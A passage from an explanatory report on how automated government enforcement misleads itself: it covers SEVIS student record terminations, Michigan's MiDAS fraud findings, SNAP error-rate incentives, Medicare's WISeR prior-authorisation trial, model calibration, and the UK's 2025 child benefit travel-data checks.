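The government defended the process and its effect. Watson agreed that it would be wrong to terminate a record just because a name appeared in the index, but said his staff had reviewed the matches case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* notes that it remains unclear whether this review spared anyone.

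Government lawyers also argued that a termination was only a "red flag" for a school or another agency to follow up, and that students such as Patel remained lawfully in the country throughout. The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument. According to DHS's own website, a student whose record is terminated for a status violation must apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. The State Department also calls SEVIS the definitive record of a student's status in its manual. Even if DHS had meant only to prompt a follow-up, universities and students had good reason to conclude from the entry that the student had lost lawful status.

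Responsibility was as spread out here as in the agent teams. DHS let State choose what action to take, and State asked DHS to carry out terminations. When the judge asked Watson whether State had contacted any students before it returned the lists, Watson said he would defer to State.

ICE restored the records on 25 April 2025, after courts around the country had ordered it to reinstate individual students. It backdated Bushireddy's restoration to the day of the termination, but the system cannot delete the earlier entry. State did not restore the roughly 3,000 visas it had revoked. Students who had lost a visa could stay and study, but if they went home, they needed a new visa to come back.

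The day after the records were reinstated, ICE issued a policy that allowed it to terminate a student's record because State had revoked the visa. A match in the police index could therefore lead State to revoke a visa, and ICE could then use the revocation as a separate reason to terminate the record. A court order in May 2025 barred DHS from reversing the reinstatements, and the campaign had not resumed by March 2026, according to AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* guide.

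Patel won his case in February 2026, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student's status*. In June, a South Dakota court ruled for a researcher whose record DHS had terminated over a dismissed drink-driving charge and a traffic violation. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that DHS had failed to identify any regulation authorising the termination.

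The judge in Bushireddy's case barred the government from terminating her record for any reason the law does not allow, but the ruling did not restore her visa. The judge considered the State Department's visa revocations unreviewable by any court. In the same week, a federal judge in Boston ruled that courts could review them and let a higher education group's lawsuit proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026).

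## Why the system reports success while it is wrong

A count of the student terminations by the reasons staff recorded would have shown thousands of violations and hardly any mistakes. A benefits office that measures its work by counting its own records has the same problem, and its totals can look better even when it makes more mistakes.

### When silence counts as proof

Suppose an office checks 1,000,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent. Its test catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged claims are fraudulent. The test classifies 95% of all claims correctly, but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

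The flags could still be useful if staff investigated each one. Instead, this office writes to everyone it has flagged, gives them two weeks to reply, and counts anyone who doesn't reply as a confirmed fraud. All the guilty end up confirmed. Of the innocent, 30% reply in time and clear themselves, and 70% miss the deadline:

| | Flagged | Confirmed | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
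| Innocent | 49,500 | 34,650 | 14,850 |
| Total | 58,500 | 43,650 | 14,850 |

Of the people the office has "confirmed" as frauds, 79% are innocent, but the test appears to work because the office's dashboard shows that it has confirmed 75% of its flags.

If *g* is the share of flagged people who are guilty and *s* is the share of innocent people who miss the deadline, the confirmed share is:

*g* + (1 − *g*)*s*

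Here that is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.7, or about 0.75. Most of this comes from *s*, which depends on things like the wording of the letters and the age of the address list. If every claimant were honest, the dashboard would still show 70%. If the address list got so out of date that 90% of innocent people missed the deadline, the figure would rise to 92%. If staff telephoned people and only 20% of the innocent ones failed to respond, it would fall to 32%, and a manager might conclude that the test had stopped working.

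The office could avoid this by reporting silence as a separate outcome and tracing a random sample of the people who did not reply. If none of the guilty had replied either, about 79 of every 100 people traced would be innocent.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency treated silence as proof of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. Its system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), used fixed decision rules. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state wanted the system because the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years.

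According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, one of the contractors, CSG, also recommended automation as a way to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional and material false statement or omission. MiDAS could find signs of an overpayment, but it had no means of determining intent. The court describes how it reached a finding anyway:

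1. MiDAS compared the wages an employer had reported for a three-month quarter with the benefits the person had received in that quarter. If the employer had not listed wages week by week, MiDAS divided them equally among the 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with fortnights.
2. If the person had both wages and benefits in the same quarter, MiDAS flagged the case and issued a questionnaire.
3. The questionnaire asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers to choose from.
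4. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and the others had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS found that they had knowingly misled the agency.
5. Three of the eight answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person had denied any intent in the first question. One was "I needed the money". The other two were that someone else had filed the claim or had reported for the person.
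6. MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpayment, a penalty and interest of 1% a month.
7. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days received a final demand. If they still did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Staff could carry out any of these steps except issuing the questionnaire, but when they decided a case they used the same decision rules.

Many people had no real chance to reply. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people whose benefits had ended long before. It posted some questionnaires to online accounts and emailed the recipients to check their accounts, but the emails did not mention fraud or eligibility. It mailed the rest to the last address on file. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, nobody updated the system, so it kept mailing the same addresses.

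The agency concluded that Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, had lied to get benefits because she did not return a questionnaire. She said she had been unaware of it. The court noted that someone had checked her account 22 times between the day the questionnaire appeared and the finding of fraud a year later, and that her own testimony suggested she had had some notice. But even if she saw the questionnaire, her failure to return it does not show that she lied.

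The agency demanded $7,095 from Cahoo as an overpayment and $28,380 as a penalty. Penalties were four times the overpayment if it was $500 or more, and twice the overpayment if it was less. She received two notices with the same title and form number, and neither mentioned the other. One said that she had quit her job voluntarily, and the other that she had intentionally misled the agency. Neither explained why the agency thought she had misled it on purpose.

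MiDAS did well by the measures the agency was watching. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency called it a huge success after it came in on time and under budget, at about $44 million. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. By the end of 2016 it held about $155 million, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. A false fraud finding added as much to these totals as a true one, provided the agency could collect the money.

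The warning signs appeared in the appeals, where lawyers for unemployed people noticed a surge in cases and judges threw out one accusation after another. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, writes in the case study *Automated Stategraft* that the company that built MiDAS maintained it was working as the state intended. That was probably true, so the agency could have tested the software thoroughly without finding the problem.

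Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings that August. In November the US Department of Labor found that Michigan had broken federal law in several ways, including by not having staff assess people's intent or credibility before deciding they had lied. When the agency later reviewed cases under a settlement, examiners overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. Some of those people may have committed fraud, but the agency had no evidence of it.

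### How often MiDAS was wrong

Published error rates for MiDAS differ, mostly because they cover different groups of cases. The best-known figure, 93%, comes from a partial review in 2016. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results of the full review.

| Cases reviewed | Who made the finding | Fraud findings reversed |
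|---|---|---|
| About 22,000, by December 2016 | Computer | 93% |
| 40,195, by August 2017 | Computer | 85% (about 34,200) |
| 22,589, by August 2017 | Computer flagged the case and an investigator took it on | 44% (about 9,900) |
| 62,784 (the two 2017 groups together) | Both | 70% (about 44,100) |

The 22,000 cases in the first row were probably an early part of the 40,195 in the second. If so, examiners reversed about 75% of the remaining 18,000, bringing the overall rate down to 85%. The 22,589 cases in the third row are a different group, despite the similar number. Kohl applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, but the full review shows that this rate is too high.

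The figures also count cases, and one person could have several. With another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals, the total was 67,739, which the agency says involved 49,910 people. At the same ratio of cases to people, the 44,100 reversals would affect about 32,500 people. Successful appeals would add some, but probably not enough to reach the 40,000 wrongly accused people that Carr and Kohl report.

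"Wrong" here means that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. In others, dividing the quarterly wages equally across weeks had put earnings into weeks when the person had none. An honest person who was overpaid $3,000 owed $3,000, but MiDAS billed them for $15,000.

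The share of automated decisions depends on how "automated" is defined. The court records an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have resulted from what the plaintiffs in the 2015 case called "auto-adjudication". In August 2017, the agency counted 64% of the findings it reviewed as resolved by a computer. A public body that describes its system as mostly human or mostly automatic should explain what a person has to do for a decision to count as human.

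Repayment took years. The agency was refunding $20.8 million in 2017, and in January 2024 a state court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people, or about $6,700 each on average before any legal costs. By then, Carr writes, some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. The federal judge in Cahoo's case refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, because people had gone through the process in different ways. The judge thought a class action might suit people the agency had found guilty only because they hadn't returned a questionnaire, but there were other obstacles for the plaintiffs in that group, such as having left the claim out of their bankruptcy papers.

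Michigan has since cut the penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. Kohl writes that the agency still treats findings as final if nobody appealed in time, and still takes wages from some people on that basis.

A language-model agent would have avoided some of MiDAS's errors. It could have read claimants' explanations in their own words instead of making them choose from eight answers. It might also have noticed that last month's letter had come back unopened. But if the office's policy treats no reply within 14 days as fraud, an agent that follows the policy will still record a finding of fraud, and the office will count it as a success.

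### An error rate that leaves out refusals

Other measures mislead because they count only some mistakes. The payment error rate for SNAP, the US food-aid scheme, is the share of benefit money that states pay out wrongly. It adds overpayments and underpayments together, so if one household gets $50 too much and another gets $50 too little, the state has $100 of errors. To calculate the rate, states together review about 50,000 households' files a year, and federal officials recheck about half, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*.

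USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%. Grocery Dive reports that the department described the errors as more than $10 billion in waste. "Waste" is misleading because part of that sum is money that households should have received but didn't.

A family that a state wrongly turns away receives no payment, so the mistake does not affect the rate. A finance commentator explained to Blake that states measure these mistakes separately, and that a state could improve its numbers while an eligible family goes without grocery money.

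The 2025 law makes a state's share of SNAP benefit costs depend on its payment error rate. Until now the federal government has paid the full cost. A state will pay 5% if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if the rate is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more. The 2025 rates are the first that may determine what states pay when this starts in 2028, according to Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data*. All but ten states had 2025 rates above 6%.

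Suppose a state issues $1 billion in benefits a year and makes $65 million of errors. Its error rate is 6.5%, so it has to pay 5% of the benefit costs, or $50 million. The state then demands extra documents from households whose cases look doubtful, which together receive $50 million a year, including $10 million in overpayments. If they all fail to produce the documents and lose their benefits, the state has $55 million of errors in $950 million of payments, a rate of 5.8%, and no longer has to pay anything. The state's official accuracy improves, although the families have lost $40 million a year that they were entitled to.

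The state could have done better by finding and correcting the $10 million of overpayments while still paying the families what they were owed. Its rate would then have fallen to about 5.6%. So the measure does reward real accuracy, but it is easier for staff to ask for another document and close the case if it does not arrive than to work out which payments are wrong.

Individual caseworkers face the same imbalance. If a payslip is missing and the caseworker wrongly approves the claim, the error may turn up in the state's sample, but wrongly refusing the claim doesn't affect the payment error rate. This is an example of Goodhart's law. A state that gave an AI tool the payment error rate as its target would build the same imbalance into every case the tool processes.

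There is no good evidence yet that states are refusing more eligible families because of the law. The new rates mostly reflect how states worked before the law passed, according to a statement from APHSA (2026), the association that represents state agencies. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that many states plan to add staff to reduce errors.

The law also temporarily rewards states for doing badly, by letting those with the highest error rates delay their payments. Alaska, at over 23%, is one of seven places with a one-year delay because of their 2025 rates. A rate of at least 13.34% in 2026 could postpone a state's payments until fiscal year 2030. A state at 13.4% could therefore be better off for a while than one at 13%, although fiscal year 2026 has ended and states can no longer change its cases.

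### When a contractor earns money by refusing

Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65, is running a trial that pays companies for the requests they refuse. The WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) started in six states in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment. If they don't, a contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The contractors are private companies that use AI alongside clinicians, but the public knows little about how the AI works.

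CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out how the contractor is paid. CMS starts with Medicare's average spending on the service in the area. It then deducts an amount for the share of claims that Medicare was already refusing in 2025, since the contractor did not produce those savings. The contractor can earn 25% of what remains, adjusted for a quality score.

For example, if a treatment costs Medicare $4,000 and Medicare already refused 10% of claims for it, the contractor earns 25% of $3,600, or $900, for a refusal and nothing for an approval. In most cases, the refusal must be the first decision on the request to count. The contractor loses the $900 if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if someone later wins an appeal.

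Suppose a contractor wrongly refuses 100 such requests, and doctors get 60 of them approved by resubmitting. The contractor still earns $36,000 for the other 40, less the cost of the extra reviews. In some of those 40 cases, the patient may have given up or the doctor may have had no time to try again. As in Michigan, the system treats an unchallenged decision as correct.

An appeal is harder than a resubmission because the doctor must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. A patient who forgoes treatment rather than risk the bill never appears in the appeal figures. The guide also allows contractors to refuse requests with technical errors or missing documents, so a refusal does not always mean the patient did not need the treatment.

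CMS argues that the safeguards remove the incentive to refuse wrongly. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists them:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria, which the trial does not change.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
- The contractor bears the cost of every resubmission, but CMS pays it only once per patient for a given service.
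- CMS audits decisions, and it can reduce or withhold payments or remove a contractor from the trial.

Doctors whose requests are nearly always approved can become exempt from review. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* points out that the procedures can hurt patients who do not need them, so an approval can be a harmful mistake too.

These are real safeguards, and MiDAS had nothing like the first. But the financial penalty for poor quality is small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the trial, obtained the rules for the quality score, which show that a low score reduces payments by 5% to 10% (EFF, 2026). In the example above, a 10% cut would leave the contractor with $32,400 for its 40 unchallenged refusals. The threat of removal may matter more, but it works only if the audits find the wrongful refusals.

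The same records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected that many requests were unjustified, so the refusals do not prove that Virtix's decisions were wrong. To judge the refusals, someone would have to check a sample of them against the patients' medical records.

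EFF obtained more than 800 further pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, published on 27 October. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what CMS found:

| Contractor | State | What CMS wrote |
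|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three |
| Zyter | Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix | Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its refusals raised questions about whether it was following the guidance |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after CMS had extended the deadline by a month |

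Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. The release contains no written replies from the other two.

The letters show that CMS was supervising its contractors and acting on complaints, but as Hanson notes, they do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) adds that CMS's formal action against Virtix concerned its slowness, not the accuracy of its AI. The evidence of delay is stronger. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone.

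CMS could see the backlogs because it was counting days. Whether a refusal was medically right is much harder to monitor, and the safeguards depend most on clinicians for that judgment. EFF questions whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). CMS could help to settle this by publishing how often clinicians overrule the software.

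The trial's legal position is also in dispute. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR substantially affects the rights of patients and providers. It concluded that CMS should therefore have submitted the notice to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and the trial continues.

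### A confident answer to the wrong question

An office that uses language models could have them rate their confidence in each case and send the doubtful cases to staff. This works only if a model gives a low rating when it lacks the information to answer correctly.

The office can measure this by asking a model questions with known answers. It then sets aside the questions the model answered correctly and calculates the share of the rest on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of saying it did not know.

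Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. On the other 100, the first gives 60 wrong answers and replies "I don't know" 40 times, while the second gives 10 wrong answers and replies "I don't know" 90 times. Both score 90%, but staff would see 90 of the second model's failures and only 40 of the first's. An office that relies on a model to flag questions it can't answer should count both kinds of failure on its own cases, because results on general questions may not carry over to claimants' files.

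*Calibration* is a better test of stated confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Good calibration helps when a model has to read a smudged date or decide whether two similar names belong to the same person, but not when the office has asked the wrong question.

The invented benefits office asks its agents only whether a traveller has a recorded return journey. An agent can answer this from the travel records with 99% confidence and be right 99% of the time. The agent is then perfectly calibrated, yet about 80% of the claims it closes belong to people who are at home. If staff review only answers below 90% confidence, they will not see the case of the mother whose ferry company kept no passenger list, because the agent is very confident that she has no recorded return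 journey.

If the office asked whether each claimant had emigrated, a well-calibrated agent with only the travel records would put the chance at about 20% for each person without a recorded return, and it should not close any of those claims on that evidence. But that estimate depends on how often the records miss a return, which the office can learn only by finding out where some of the claimants live.

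Counting non-replies as confirmed fraud can also spoil a model's calibration. Suppose the office that flagged 58,500 people for fraud uses those cases to train a model to predict which ones will be marked "confirmed". For a typical flagged claimant, a perfectly calibrated model would estimate a 75% chance of fraud, when the true chance is 15%. If the office then tests the model on more of its own records, the model will pass, because 75% of those records are marked "confirmed". The model would fail only if the office tested it on cases in which staff had reached the people who never replied.

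## How volume and delay multiply the harm: the UK child benefit checks of 2025

If an office's own figures hide its mistakes, it may go on making them until enough of the people affected complain. How many people it harms by then depends on how fast it works, how long it takes to notice and stop, and how often it is wrong:

wrongful actions = actions per week × (detection delay + stopping delay) × wrongful action rate

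Both delays are in weeks. If an office takes 100 adverse actions a week, half of them wrongly, and needs eight weeks to notice the errors and two more to stop, it will have wronged 500 people.

Australia's unlawful cancellations totalled 985 over about 117 weeks, or eight or nine a week. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, noticed and stopped a similar problem in 2025 after about 13 weeks, but by then it had suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants, about 14,400 of whom turned out to be eligible. HMRC used no agents. It matched two sets of records, and its staff worked through the resulting list.

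### What the pilot tested

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may not hear from a family again until the child is 16. It can therefore keep paying for years after a family has emigrated. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, about using travel records to find claimants who had left.

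HMRC knew that these travel records were an imperfect proxy for where someone lives. The records come mainly from details that passengers give before travelling, so they include people who then missed or cancelled the trip. The Home Office advised that travel records could be used to start an enquiry but could not determine residence on their own.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, published in June 2026, describes a pilot that ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office checked them against airline data and returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant having died.

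Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax, and ruled out another 527 who still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the country.

In the pilot, HMRC found that 2,245 of the people whose payments it suspended were ineligible, or 61%, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks. It thought this rate justified suspending payments before hearing from the claimant. It also estimated that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually expects at least £3. But the pilot had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible people, the other 39%. Some of the 2,245 may have been eligible too, because HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply, treating silence as proof of ineligibility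 much as Michigan had.

### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC agreed two changes at a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff in May 2025. It had planned to use staff experienced in checking tax credits for the rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading a payroll record takes some judgement because a payment may be a pension or come from an international employer. HMRC considered this too complicated for inexperienced staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, long after the payments had stopped.

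HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, put less emphasis on staffing when he appeared before the MPs who oversee the department. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he says officials moved the check to streamline the larger operation and wrongly judged that this would make no material difference.

The workshop also changed the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to confirm claims protected by the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. The new letter had more than 70 questions and was 14 pages long, up from six. HMRC sent it without testing it first, and sent it to all travellers to those countries, whatever their nationality. HMRC believes most people in the rollout received the long letter, but could not tell the auditors how many.

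The remaining change was unintended. The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office's matching for the rollout went back five years. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had started, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question parents about an absence that ended before their child was born.

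A cross-government board that had reviewed the pilot's results gave final approval for wider use in July 2025, two months after the workshop. HMRC regarded the changes as internal and did not tell the board about them. The board's remit covered data sharing, not the handling of cases, but the board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear of major changes. Within HMRC, no single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes.

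The pilot's 61% therefore described a different process, in which experienced staff had already removed people with jobs in the UK. HMRC could have estimated the effect of moving that check from the pilot's own records. If it had also suspended the 527 people whom the check removed, 1,938 of 4,183 suspensions would have been wrong, or 46% instead of 39%. The pilot could not show what the long letter or the five-year period would do, because it had tested neither. In the rollout, about 61% of suspensions were wrong. (By coincidence, this is the same as the pilot's figure for people who were ineligible.)

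### From 300 enquiries a week to 5,000

HMRC suspended payments immediately for each new enquiry in this table, except for about 370 cases at the end of October. The figures come from the National Audit Office, which used HMRC's unaudited records.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls as a share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 219 | 219 | 1 | 0% |
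| 4 August | 431 | 646 | 14 | 2% |
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10% |
| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9% |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 7% |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 5% |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12% |
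| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16% |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19% |

HMRC opened 1,999 enquiries in the first seven weeks and 22,171 in the next seven. It began opening them faster in mid-September, before it knew the outcome of most of its first cases. By then it had closed only about 240 of the first 1,999, partly because claimants had a month to reply.

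According to Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's written answer to an MP, HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October. That makes the detection delay about 11 weeks. HMRC stopped opening enquiries about two weeks later. Over the 13 weeks it averaged 1,830 suspensions a week, and the formula gives:

1,830 × (11 + 2) × 0.61 ≈ 14,500

This has to be close to the actual 14,400, because the average comes from the same total. The formula is more useful for estimating what would have happened if HMRC had acted differently. If it had opened only 300 enquiries a week from mid-September, the total by the end of October would have been about 4,100 instead of 24,170, and about 2,500 of those would have been into eligible people. But HMRC would also have found only about 1,600 ineligible claimants in that time instead of 9,300, and would have kept paying the rest for longer.

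The rollout suspended about ten times as many eligible people as the pilot had. It made 6.5 times as many suspensions, and the share that were wrong was about 1.6 times as high, so volume contributed far more than the higher error rate. Even at the pilot's error rate, HMRC would have suspended about 9,200 eligible people in the rollout.

An average also doesn't show that a week's delay did more harm as the pace increased. In August, another week meant about 300 more enquiries. In the week of 20 October, after HMRC knew of the problem, it opened 5,983. About 5,600 of these were immediate suspensions, and at the overall error rate about 3,400 were of eligible people. When HMRC stopped, more than 14,000 matches were still waiting. Staff would have got through them in less than three weeks at the pace of the week of 20 October.

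HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. Its staff made each decision to suspend payments, using guidance and considering other circumstances, such as a request for more time. Staff therefore had a chance to stop each mistake, but without the payroll check they had little evidence beyond the travel record.

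Relying on staff did limit how quickly HMRC could suspend payments. HMRC had about 38,500 matches to investigate, and a fleet of agents could have suspended all of those payments in the first week, when HMRC received one call about the scheme.

### Could the phone calls have served as an alarm?

HMRC did not directly measure how the scheme was treating claimants, but it counted their calls. In the week of 29 September, calls rose from 8% to 13% of active enquiries, about two weeks before HMRC recognised the problem. If it had stopped opening enquiries at the end of that week, it would have avoided 14,606 enquiries, or 60% of the total. If stopping had then taken two weeks, as it did in October, HMRC would have avoided only the last 5,983.

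Choosing 13% as the alarm level is easy in hindsight. The measure had already reached 10% in the week of 11 August, on just 85 calls, and then fallen to 5% by early September, so an official might reasonably have expected the later rise to pass too. HMRC would have needed comparable figures from the pilot to know what was normal.

Yet the August reading may have reflected a real problem. The payroll check had already moved, so HMRC was probably suspending payments to eligible people from the first week. A pause to investigate would also have caused little disruption, because the scheme was opening only about 300 enquiries a week.

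The result also depends on which enquiries the calls are divided by. People are most likely to ring soon after a letter arrives, but the active enquiries include many older cases. Dividing each week's calls by the previous week's new enquiries gives 62% in the week of 8 September, 45% in the week of 29 September and 61% in the week of 20 October. By this measure, the warning came in early September and had weakened by the time the other measure jumped.

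A rise in calls could even have looked like success, because HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries. In an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC justified the suspensions partly by saying they would prompt people to make contact. In the same document, it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible.

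HMRC saw no overall increase in child benefit complaints that could have warned it of the problem, but the scheme affected only about one in 290 of the families receiving the benefit. HMRC's own staff may have noticed more. Tomlinson told Parliament that compliance teams had a way to share feedback and weekly figures, but said HMRC does not routinely publish such information.

The calls were a good reason to look at some cases, but HMRC could not tell from them how many callers were eligible. Running the payroll check on the 871 enquiries active in mid-August would have been a better test. HMRC trained the new staff to do a simplified version of the check by the end of October, so it could probably have done the same in August.

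### How many people were eligible

HMRC had closed nearly all the cases by 27 July 2026. Marks (2026), in a letter to the Treasury Committee, reports that about 14,400 people were eligible and 9,300 were not, and that the scheme had protected about £60 million of public money. HMRC had originally expected to save £128 million in the first year. The letter also shows how the results changed over time:

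| End of | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

An earlier, higher estimate is still in circulation. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible by the end of December, or 71% of those whose payments it had suspended. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the web page for a parliamentary inquiry into the scheme, also says HMRC had reinstated payments in over 70% of cases.

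That figure was provisional because eligible people tend to settle their cases first. A family still at its old address can answer the letter, but HMRC has to wait for a deadline to pass before it decides against a family that has left. Marks told the MPs to expect 30% to 50% to eventually prove ineligible.

The 71% was also wrong when he gave it. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises his letter of 13 March, in which he explained that HMRC had mistakenly counted cases it had assessed but never opened. The corrected figure for the end of December is 12,800, or about 54% of all enquiries.

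The final figures have weaknesses too. Marks said in January that 5,600 people had not responded to letters or phone calls, and that HMRC therefore treated them as having left the country. Over the next two months, the number found ineligible rose from 1,000 to 9,600, so many of those findings were probably based on a lack of response. Most of these people may well have left, since letters to an old address often go unanswered. But the total had fallen to 9,300 by July, after some people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

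Some of the 14,400 may not have been entitled. Once HMRC realised its mistake, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone, without sending documents. HMRC thinks this explains why it found 38% of the matches ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The National Audit Office included people removed by payroll checks in both figures. Even if the true share of eligible people was the same as in the pilot, HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 11,000 people.

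The simplified payroll check cleared 5,327 people in October and November. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* excludes them from its count of "over 8000" eligible people suspended. The check would probably have cleared more people if staff had done it at the start, because some employed people had already proved their eligibility in other ways. It could not have cleared everyone, since PAYE does not cover the self-employed.

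Some eligible people had never left the country. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had flown out and come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the airline data did not cover.

HMRC investigated 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible. Many people there use Dublin airport, and someone who flies out of Belfast and returns through Dublin crosses an open land border, where the crossing isn't recorded. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal the problem.

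That seems doubtful. If 90% of those 140 people were eligible, there would have been 126 eligible people, compared with about 55 at the pilot's overall rate. The payroll check may have removed some of them first, but separating the results by region would probably still have shown a large difference.

HMRC apologised and backdated the payments of everyone it found eligible. By April 2026 it had also paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It could not tell the auditors how long families waited on average, but it had closed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about 1,000 eligible people were still waiting for a decision in January. At 2026-27 rates, a suspension costs a family with two children about £45 a week.

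### The restart

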